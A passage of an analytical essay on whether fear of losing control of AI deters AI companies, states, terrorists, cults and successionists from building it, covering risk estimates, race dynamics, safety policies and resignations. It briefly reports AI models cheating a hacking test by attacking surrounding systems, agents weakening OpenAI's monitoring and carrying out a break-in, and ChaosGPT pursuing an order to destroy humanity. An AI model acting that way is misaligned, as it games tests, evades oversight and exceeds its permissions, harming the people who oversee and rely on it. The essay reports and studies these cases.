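| October 2023 | Amodei | "somewhere between 10 and 25%" | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation |
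| March 2024 | Musk | "about 10% or 20%" | AI ends humanity |
| September 2026 | Hubinger | ">10% within the next decade" | AI kills all humans |

Most of these figures are well above the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey, though the questions differ. Amodei's estimate includes misuse and war between states as well as faults in the AI, so his figure for loss of control alone must be lower. Hubinger came closest to the belief that is supposed to deter racing when he wrote that Anthropic, despite its best efforts, did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on the way to one.

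The LessWrong formula described earlier implies that someone who sees a 25% chance of catastrophe should keep a mutual pause if catastrophe is more than three times as bad as victory is good. Many people would think extinction worse than that, so the leaders' stated fears could well be strong enough to sustain a pause if one existed. But in the same model, joining a race already under way is better than abstaining at almost any level of danger. An executive who is sure that others will build the technology anyway can therefore sincerely fear it and still build it.

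### The reasons they give

Anthropic's safety rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), warn that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The argument can be right, but it depends on how rivals react. Suppose that a race among the existing companies has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe. A more careful company joins, with a 20% chance of finishing first and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. The overall risk falls to 22%. But if the newcomer makes the others hurry, and their risk rises from 25% to about 29%, the benefit disappears. To lower the overall risk, a careful company has to be much safer than its rivals and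 also avoid speeding them up.

Another reason is that safety researchers need the most capable models. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that many serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so a laboratory without such systems could not study those problems. This is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to advanced models, but a weaker one for building them faster or founding another company to do so. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, without their having to build a rival to ChatGPT.

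Company leaders also point to AI's benefits. Fortune (2025) reported an interview in which Amodei said that his father's death drives both his urgency about beneficial AI and his warnings about its risks. If AI would cure diseases, delaying it would mean that some people die who could have been saved. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Even if AI ended all death on the day it arrived, a year's delay would save more of the people now living than would die during it, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% can reject a year's delay on these grounds only if they believe it would hardly reduce the risk.

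Finally, developers think they can learn to control what they build. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. The test gave models very hard hacking tasks and let them cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests when OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. The new model, Astra, never tried. This is progress on one kind of misbehaviour, but OpenAI designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong, and the agents it described in October misbehaved in a different way, by weakening OpenAI's monitoring.

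### How the argument about rivals produced more rivals

The belief that someone else will build dangerous AI anyway helped to create two of today's leading developers. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he doubted humanity could be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December. (The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.)

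Fear of losing control was only part of the motive. In September 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create one. In that case the AI would be doing what Hassabis wanted, so this was a fear of misuse. Like other fears of misuse, it was a reason to build first.

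OpenAI made one promise that could have slowed a race. In its 2018 charter, it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. Typically this would apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. There is no public sign that OpenAI has acted on the promise. The promise leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is careful enough, and a company can nearly always find a reason to think a competitor isn't.

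In 2021 Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and at first they tried to avoid speeding up their rivals. The company had a version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research, and released it to the public only in March 2023, when other companies' products had narrowed the gap. A month later TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

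Elon Musk registered his own AI company, xAI, in March 2023. Later that month he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months.

In 2015 Altman saw one dangerous leader. There are now at least four large American developers, and founders of three of them said they were worried about the others. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually mean more danger. Each new company also adds another independent judgement about what is safe, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse.

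### Money, status and who takes the job

404 Media reports that many critics of the companies think warnings about AI serve the companies themselves, by making their products seem more powerful and helping established firms influence regulation. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has reportedly suggested that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and so wants to control the industry. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie", according to Fortune.

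Marketing explains some of the companies' public warnings, but it poorly explains what employees say when they have something to lose by speaking. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, gave up his equity to leave Anthropic in September 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He wrote that executives soften their language for the press, and that he hears the same people "express fear privately" (quoted at length in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Private statements can be self-serving too. In 2015 Altman was writing to a rich man who was known to fear AI and whose support he wanted.

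Money can explain why people keep building AI even if they sincerely fear losing control of it. Someone with valuable shares in an AI company has a strong incentive to accept the argument that stopping would achieve nothing.

The 2017 email is unusually direct evidence about status and power. In it, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk he had shown them how important absolute control was to him. They told Altman they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They were hardly neutral, since they were in the middle of a quarrel about who would run OpenAI, but they knew both men well and believed that a wish to be in charge might be mixed with the wish to keep AI safe.

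Who chooses to work at these companies probably matters too. People who think AI will almost certainly kill everyone rarely take jobs building it, and people who see no danger have little reason to found a company devoted to safety. The leaders who remain tend to think the risk is high enough to make their caution valuable but low enough to let them continue. Their agreement on a figure of 10 or 20% is therefore weak evidence that the figure is right. Fear may also deter more people than the behaviour of AI companies suggests, since the people it deters work elsewhere.

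### What the companies promised about stopping

Anthropic once made the firmest promise to pause. Its 2023 policy, which PC Gamer quotes, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. But even the first version made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. A revision in October 2024 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

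In February 2026 Anthropic removed the general promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving what it calls a highly capable model, meaning one that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost or would accompany a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

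- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

These promises are close to the best strategies in the game theory, because a leader has time to wait and a company in a stag hunt should match its rivals' restraint. But they don't cover the situation Anthropic expects, in which a careless rival is close behind. They also require a great deal of evidence. If each of four relevant competitors had an independent 80% chance of proving itself careful, the chance that all four would do so would be only 41%.

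Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, and says it would strongly consider doing so. But it has also agreed in advance on a procedure for building a system that it considers dangerous. If it goes ahead mainly because it would add little to the danger from rivals, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has power over the board, must both approve. It must also acknowledge publicly when its models pose significant risks.

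OpenAI's rules allow something similar. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. These conditions would prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it could still lower its safeguards as the least careful company lowered its own.

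Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no equivalent promise to delay if Google is ahead. It notes that some safeguards help society only if all relevant organisations adopt them. When Google decides whether a model that could be misused is safe enough to release, it may consider that similar models with few safeguards are already available. Most importantly for loss of control, Google requires safeguards against a misaligned model before releasing it or using it internally in high-risk ways, but not before developing it further.

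| | If a rival goes ahead without safeguards | Main changes since the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No promise to delay, unless Anthropic is clearly in the lead | Looser: dropped the general promise to pause. Tighter: regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases |
| OpenAI | May lower its requirements, but must stay more protective than the rival | Looser: added this option. Tighter: compulsory monitoring of more training and tests, and outside assessors |
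| Google | May treat its own release as adding little danger of misuse | Tighter: set conditions for models that might evade oversight, and raised security standards |

Google's change matters because its September 2025 version treated misalignment as exploratory and set no standard for acceptable risk. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the new version, describes it as an improvement but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. All three companies have added precautions since 2025, but Anthropic and OpenAI have also made it easier for themselves to keep building when a rival does.

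### The autumn of 2026

Coxon had worked on the early stage of model training at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September with a series of posts saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to self-improving superintelligence. According to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), the series got 169 million views, 28 times as many as for the safety researcher Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, but set out a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. They apparently agreed about most of the danger but not about whether leaving would reduce it.

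Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Within days Altman backed him and said OpenAI would match a commitment Anthropic had made about outside evaluators, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). But Amodei wrote that companies would need a waiver from American antitrust law to coordinate their pace. Altman answered that OpenAI would not wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

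On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including the exchange about the waiver. Public support for the same idea is weak evidence of a secret agreement. But the suit shows why Amodei was worried, since American courts usually find it illegal for competitors to agree to produce less.

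Antitrust law therefore hinders the more promising kind of restraint, because companies take a legal risk if they agree with rivals to slow down together. A company can legally slow down alone, but the models suggest this is rarely in its interest. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) nevertheless call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance seems a sensible compromise, because companies could share test results and warnings without agreeing on how fast to build, though it would not produce a joint pause.

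David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports, and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

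Whether leaving helps probably depends on the job. Coxon's work made models more capable, so his departure slightly reduced the effort behind the race. When someone like Robinson leaves, the company may keep building at the same speed with less scrutiny. Earlier departures from OpenAI also led to the founding of Anthropic, though Bengio was asking people to leave such companies altogether. The resignations show that fear can deter individuals, but an employer that can hire a replacement has little reason to stop, and the resignations had not visibly slowed either company by December.

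### When fear did slow a model down

AI companies have delayed or restricted models several times, usually because they were afraid of what customers or criminals might do with them.

| Date | What the company did | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for nine months | Misuse |
| 2022 | Anthropic kept its first Claude from the public | Speeding up the race |
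| April 2026 | Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations | Misuse |
| July and August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer | Loss of control |
| August 2026 | OpenAI slowed the development and release of Astra | Both |

City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that Anthropic later restricted a less-protected version of another model, Mythos 5.1, to a few American organisations. Such restrictions don't show that a company fears losing control, because it still trains and uses the model.

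OpenAI's pause in July is the clearest exception, since the break-in that month involved no malicious user. Astra is a mixed case. OpenAI first attributed the slowdown to the model's hacking ability, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models for such a reason. In September OpenAI explained that it had to guard against both malicious people using Astra and Astra taking unauthorised actions by itself. The second danger also applied during development.

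OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Staff must also pause any activity that triggers the most serious kind of alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If OpenAI thought the danger was only good publicity, it would probably have chosen cheaper and less disruptive precautions.

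OpenAI's leaders had worried about superintelligence since 2015, but they paused training only after a break-in at another company prompted them to. Even then, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance the sector and to prepare for the same kind of development outside OpenAI (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not join the pause. In mid-August it said that its most capable models would not require one if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, 40 days after the alert that exposed the break-in.

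## Would isolated states, terrorists and cults be deterred?

The companies building advanced AI at least want to stay in control of it. Some other actors might not care about control, because they expect to be destroyed anyway or want destruction. Most of these actors cannot build the most capable AI themselves, so what they want is a separate question from what they could do.

| Actor | What it wants | What losing control of AI would mean to it | What it could do now |
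|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated regime that feels secure | To stay in power | Risking everything it has | Adapt or steal existing models |
| Regime facing defeat or overthrow | To stay in power | Perhaps little worse than what it already expects | Adapt or steal existing models |
| Armed group with a political aim | A particular outcome, and supporters | Failure | Use existing models |
| Cult or individual seeking mass death | Destruction | Not a cost, and possibly the aim | Use existing models |
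| Supporter of AI succession | A better successor to humanity | Not a cost if the AI deserves to take over | In a few cases, help to build the most capable AI |

### Leaders with little left to lose

A leader who expects to fall from power may take a gamble that is bad for the country, because failure would leave the leader no worse off. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied the idea to war, and in their account leaders exploit information that citizens lack. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that a leader can have good reason to gamble even when nobody is hiding information.

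In their model, the outcome of a war runs from 0 (total defeat) to 1 (total victory). The leader needs the support of more than half of an influential group, and each member's chance of supporting the leader equals the outcome. With 200 members, their formula gives the leader these chances of staying in office:

| Outcome of the war | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in office | 0.2% | 8% | 50% | 92% | 99.8% |

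A leader who is cautious when winning can be reckless when losing, because a gamble can then improve the chance of survival. A leader heading for an outcome of 0.4 has an 8% chance of surviving. If a risky new weapon offers an even chance of 0.3 or 0.5, the average outcome is still 0.4, but the leader's chance of survival rises to 25%. For a leader heading for 0.6, a gamble of the same size would lower the chance of survival from 92% to 75%.

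Goemans and Fey's main case is Germany's decision in early 1917 to let its submarines sink merchant ships without warning. Germany's leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war, but they were desperate for a peace good enough to satisfy their supporters at home. Britain knew how dangerous the submarines were and still would not offer terms that might have made the gamble unnecessary. The United States declared war in April 1917, and Germany lost.

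Superintelligence could be a worse gamble than a submarine campaign, because failure might kill the leader and everyone else. Whether this risk deters a leader depends on what he expects to happen if he doesn't take it. Suppose a dictator values staying in power at 100 and has a 5% chance of doing so on his present course. A hurried superintelligence project would save his regime if the engineers kept control of the system, and cause a catastrophe otherwise.

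| How the dictator sees it | Value of the present course | Chance of losing control needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat means execution, and a catastrophe would be no worse (both 0) | 5 | Above 95% |
| Defeat means comfortable exile (30), and a catastrophe means death (0) | 33.5 | Above about 67% |
| Defeat means execution (0), but a catastrophe would be far worse (−100) | 5 | Above about 48% |

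The numbers are invented, but all three thresholds are far above the risk that experts and company leaders typically estimate. A warning based on those estimates would not stop a cornered dictator who thought the project could work. An offer of safe exile might help more than a better technical argument. Rivals could also delay a gamble by keeping the regime from becoming so desperate, though they may have other reasons to want it gone.

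People also seem to take more risks when they face a loss, even without an office to protect. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble was worse on average, but 92% chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80% preferred the certain 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory partly on this reversal. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues put the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and reproduced the results for 94% of the questions, though some effects were weaker.

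The pattern depends on the loss being likely. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between a certain loss of 5 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, 83% chose the certain loss. Prospect theory therefore fits a leader who is nearly sure of defeat much better than one who only fears a slow decline. The choices were also hypothetical and involved only money.

### North Korea

North Korea is an obvious candidate for a reckless AI project because it is isolated, armed with nuclear weapons and willing to break international rules. But its leader, Kim Jong Un, does not appear to be facing ruin, though a war could change that within days. *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026) reports that monthly trade with China had reached its highest level since 2017, President Xi had visited in June, and North Korean hackers had stolen about $2 billion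 in cryptocurrency during 2025. By Goemans and Fey's reasoning, a ruler in this position has a lot to lose and should avoid wild gambles.

North Korea's regime wants AI. At a party congress in early 2026, it announced that every branch of the armed forces would adopt it (Vu, *North Korea’s Risky Bet on Military AI*, 2026). In October, Kim called for "absolute superiority" in drones (AsiaOne, *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use*, 2026). The same month, an exhibition in Pyongyang featured what seems to be the country's first AI chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom.

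Analysts at 38North, an American research group that studies North Korea, think the chatbot probably runs on an open-weight model, which anybody can download, from an American or Chinese laboratory. Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026) reports their view that the lack of large data centres could prevent North Korea from running the most advanced models. Television footage appeared to show software that screens questions before they reach the model. *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that an on-screen notice forbids political and "uncultured" questions. The regime is evidently worried about losing control of what people read, but this has little to do with fear of an AI that nobody can shut down.

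No public evidence suggests that fear of superintelligence is holding North Korea back. Shortages of hardware and electricity are enough to explain its position. According to a South Korean state think tank cited by the Institute for the Study of War, North Korea uses two Nvidia graphics chips and a Qualcomm phone processor for its AI work, all of them designs from 2018 or earlier. Vu puts North Korea's electricity output in 2024 at 4.2% of South Korea's. The Moscow Times' *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia* (2025) says that North Korea has only three working semiconductor plants, and that Russia, its likeliest partner, imports the advanced chips it needs for itself. Even if North Korea could spend all the cryptocurrency it stole in 2025 on AI, the total would be less than 1% of what Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta invested that year.

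A shortage of skilled people seems to be a smaller problem. Vu sees no lack of staff. In NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*, a programmer who studied in Pyongyang before defecting says the country has "the talent and can develop it". But training a very large model is a different skill from programming, and few North Koreans can have learned it at home without the chips.

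North Koreans may be learning about AI by working for foreign companies. A 2016 United Nations resolution bars scientific cooperation with the country, as 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) notes, but thousands of North Koreans work remotely for foreign companies under false identities. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes one who used a language model to answer technical questions during an interview with an AI organisation. About 20 other companies offering AI work showed interest in him the same day. The government authorises some of these workers to steal their employers' technology. According to the article, the regime usually takes the easiest route, modifying free software or buying stolen passwords instead of developing its own tools.

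If this habit continues, North Korea will be deciding whether to copy a superintelligence that somebody else has built, not whether to build its own. By then the original developer may appear to have it under control, which would make the warnings less persuasive.

North Korea could lose control of AI sooner through its nuclear forces. Its 2022 law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. Vu suggests that AI could let missiles choose targets and retaliate after losing contact with the leadership, but warns that the AI might mistake a broken communications link for an attack. An AI far less capable than a superintelligence could make that mistake. But a regime that fears an attack on its leaders may accept this danger to make retaliation certain, as the Soviet Union did with its "dead hand" system.

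### Groups with political aims

An armed group fighting for regional independence or a religious state cannot achieve either with an AI that nobody controls. It also depends on supporters for money, shelter and recruits, and most of them do not want to die. If its leaders believed the warnings about superintelligence, they would have good reason not to pursue it.

The history of terrorism gives this some support. In the 1970s the analyst Brian Jenkins wrote that terrorists wanted a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead. They could have killed far more people with ordinary bombs, so their restraint was at least partly a choice. Too much killing can divide a group, repel its supporters and provoke a government into destroying it. In August 1998, for example, the Real IRA, a breakaway Irish republican group, killed 29 people with a car bomb in Omagh. Irish nationalists were so outraged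 that the group announced a ceasefire within weeks.

Weapons with unpredictable effects can also harm the groups that use them. In 1990 the Tamil Tigers, who were fighting for a separate state in Sri Lanka, released chlorine gas at an army camp, and some of it drifted back over their own fighters. They are not known to have used it again. The accident may have deterred them, but they also had to keep their supporters abroad, and conventional weapons served them well enough.

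Jenkins later changed his summary to say that terrorists now wanted "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead", according to *CBRN Terrorism*. Religious groups in particular seemed less concerned about public opinion. Yet an article from E-International Relations argues that even al-Qaeda's top leaders had little to gain and much to lose from a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons, although their enemies' warnings had helped to interest them in such weapons.

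Groups with political aims may still seek weapons of mass destruction. *Breaking taboos*, a study of insurgents who seek chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finds that some groups pursue them as part of a strategy to spread mass fear. Islamic State used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria while it was trying to govern territory there. But it used agents whose effects stayed near the battlefield, much as states have usually preferred biological weapons that do not spread from person to person. A group like this would want an AI that it could control and use to frighten its enemies.

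After the gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with an unconventional weapon within five or ten years, as *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recounts. More than 30 years later, nobody has done so on the scale they feared. This could be because few groups want to or because the weapons are hard to make, and it is hard to tell how much each reason matters. For AI, only the first reason is reassuring, because a capable model is much easier to copy than a weapon is to make.

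### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the group behind the Tokyo attack, is the best-studied example of people who sought mass death and had the money to pursue it. Shoko Asahara, a yoga teacher, founded the group in the 1980s. He combined Buddhist and Hindu ideas with Christian prophecies of Armageddon, and taught that his followers would survive a coming world war and build a new society. He also taught that killing could be a kindness, because it stopped the victim from accumulating more bad karma. In 1990 he and 24 followers stood for the Japanese parliament, and all lost. Around that time, the group's leaders began trying to cause the disaster he had predicted.

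Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars and a number of trained scientists. Its biological programme failed, and its repeated attempts to spread disease are not known to have made anyone ill. Its chemical programme produced the nerve agent sarin, which members used to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. On 20 March 1995 they released sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

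*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) examines why the group did not kill more people. It is based partly on long interviews with leading members, some of them on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). Asahara's absolute authority made it easy to start expensive projects, but he tended to give the work to people he trusted rather than those who were best at it, and he often changed his mind. The police were remarkably slow to act, yet even the expectation of a raid disrupted the work. Aum rushed the Tokyo attack because its leaders thought the police were about to move against them.

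Aum Shinrikyo's attitude to danger matters more for the claim about deterrence. Danzig and colleagues found that the group continued its weapons programmes despite repeated accidents. Bleek's *Aum Shinrikyo’s biological weapons efforts* similarly concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the group. People willing to handle nerve agents badly for years would probably not have abandoned an AI project because an expert thought it unsafe.

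Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, expected his followers to inherit the world, so a superintelligence that killed everyone would have defeated his purpose. If he had believed that nobody could control such a system, he might have rejected it. He might equally have decided that it would spare the faithful. He would have been hard to deter with evidence because he could reinterpret any warning as part of his prophecy.

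*CBRN Annotated Bib*, a survey of writing on terrorism and unconventional weapons, found that people on both sides of the debate about the threat cite Aum. Sceptics stress how little it achieved with so much money, while others stress that a small religious group got as far as it did. Both points apply to AI, but Aum had to make its weapons from scratch, and most of its failures happened while making them. A similar group today could start with a finished model.

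### How many people want everyone dead?

Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, complained that researchers had written a great deal about technologies that might end humanity but very little about who would use them. Torres calls the danger from such people agential risk. A later chapter, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes four possible aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war and causing human extinction. Asahara aimed to start an apocalyptic war and possibly to kill a large part of humanity, but not to cause human extinction.

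People who want humanity to go extinct are usually called "omnicidal". A 1990s text in the name of the Gaia Liberation Front, which may have been a single person, called for human extinction to save the Earth. Others think life contains so much suffering that nobody should have to live it, or simply hate people. Most people with such views are harmless. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for example, only asks people to stop having children.

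Nobody appears to have a reliable estimate of how many people would act on a wish to kill everyone, since some who announce it in a rage may not mean it and anyone with a serious plan has good reason to hide it. *Who shapes global risk*, a review that draws on Torres's work, points out that very few groups have had the power to cause a global catastrophe. Most murderous people therefore could not cause one, but this protection weakens as powerful technology becomes easier to obtain.

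The risk depends heavily on how many people have the means to end humanity. If one person in a million would do so given the chance, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide. If 1,000 randomly chosen people had the means, there would be a 0.1% chance that at least one of them had the wish. The chance would be about 10% with 100,000 people and 63% with a million. People with access to advanced AI are not a random sample, since employers screen their staff and few people who want to end humanity complete a doctorate in machine learning. But screening does not help once anyone can download a model.

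Fear of losing control cannot deter someone who wants to kill everyone. For that person, the loss D in the LessWrong formula becomes a gain, so a higher risk makes the project more attractive. They might still give up because an uncontrolled AI may not kill anyone, or because there are simpler methods for someone who wants to kill immediately.

In April 2023, an anonymous programmer ran ChaosGPT, a version of Auto-GPT, a free program that let OpenAI's GPT-4 pursue a goal over many steps. The programmer told it to destroy humanity, dominate and manipulate people, and become immortal. It searched the internet for information about nuclear weapons, tried and failed to recruit another AI agent, and posted threats on Twitter until the site suspended its account. The project was probably a joke or a bid for attention, and it was never dangerous. Still, it shows that within weeks of GPT-4's release,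 someone was willing to publicly tell an AI to destroy humanity.

### People who would welcome a successor

Some people think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity. Unlike Aum, most of them want a better future and do not want anyone to suffer. But they do not see the end of human control as a loss, so warning them that humans could lose control of AI does little to deter them.

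A few are prominent. Larry Page co-founded Google and in 2015 was running the company that owned DeepMind. At a party that year, he said that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, as the physicist Max Tegmark recalled in a book cited by Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Page also accused Elon Musk there of being a "specieist" for preferring humans, according to press reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). Both accounts come from other people's memories of the conversation, including Musk's.

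Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award in 2025, wrote in 2023 that people should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". A *Wall Street Journal* essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, counts him among a small but influential group who hold this view. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that favours developing technology as fast as possible, said in a 2022 statement of principles that it had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life".

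Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises meetings about building what he calls a "worthy successor". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes a New York meeting where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, protested that AI could be "just a tool for us". Faggella called him brave and said most people in the room disagreed with him.

Successionists who want a "worthy" successor are easier to deter than they may seem. Someone who hopes that AI will be conscious, creative or wiser than people would be horrified if humanity died out and left behind a machine that felt nothing and pursued some trivial goal. If developers can't tell what a system values, whether it would deserve to inherit the world is as uncertain as whether they can control it. Fear of a worthless successor should therefore restrain a careful successionist. One who thinks that greater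 intelligence always brings better values, or that succession is inevitable, has no such reason to wait.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the *Wall Street Journal*, in remarks that Futurism quotes, that few people hold these beliefs but that they occupy "stations of great influence". This is his impression, and there seems to be no good survey of AI developers' beliefs. The number of successionists matters less than the number of terrorists would, because a successionist may already work at a company that trains the most capable models. But a single researcher can't usually decide how a large company builds or guards its AI, and would need colleagues who want to stay alive to agree to the plan or fail to notice it.

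### Training a model and using one

Neither North Korea nor any terrorist group or cult can train a frontier system, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. The work takes huge data centres, several hundred specialists and billions of dollars. So at present it hardly matters whether fear would stop them from racing to superintelligence.

Using an existing AI model takes only an internet connection. In May 2025 a young man who believed that nobody should be born bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. American prosecutors later said that he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. He had no reason to care whether anyone could control a superintelligence, because the program he used was not one and he already expected to die.

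Less extreme users have only slightly more reason to be deterred. A North Korean worker who gets through a job interview with the help of a language model can see that it does what he wants. Even if he knew the warnings about superintelligence, he could reasonably think that cheating in one interview did nothing to bring it closer. His government has also profited from AI. North Korean hackers are believed to have used it to attack the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in what Harrison Dupré says may be the most lucrative theft in history.

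Stealing a frontier model is an intermediate case between training one and using one. A thief avoids the cost of development, but running the model still takes more computing power than most groups own. A government or gang that steals a model to make money will usually want it to stay obedient, so warnings that AI is hard to control might at least encourage precautions. But the thief would probably lack the monitoring systems and staff the developer relied on. Even OpenAI was slow to notice the break-in at Hugging Face, and a thief with old chips and a handful of engineers would be unlikely to do better.

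Releasing a model on purpose requires the least restraint and skill. Someone who wants chaos could run a stolen or downloaded model unsupervised and not try to stop it. With the models of 2023, this produced ChaosGPT, but the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in were far more capable. As models improve, a group may be able to release a system it could never have built, without having raced to get one.

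## What does this mean for stopping the spread of advanced AI?

Governments that believed nobody could control a superintelligence would find it easier to agree not to build one and to accept the inspections this would require. But someone would still have to carry out the inspections and stop anyone who didn't share that belief. The longest experience with this problem comes from nuclear weapons, which far more states could have built than did.

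### Why states give up nuclear weapons

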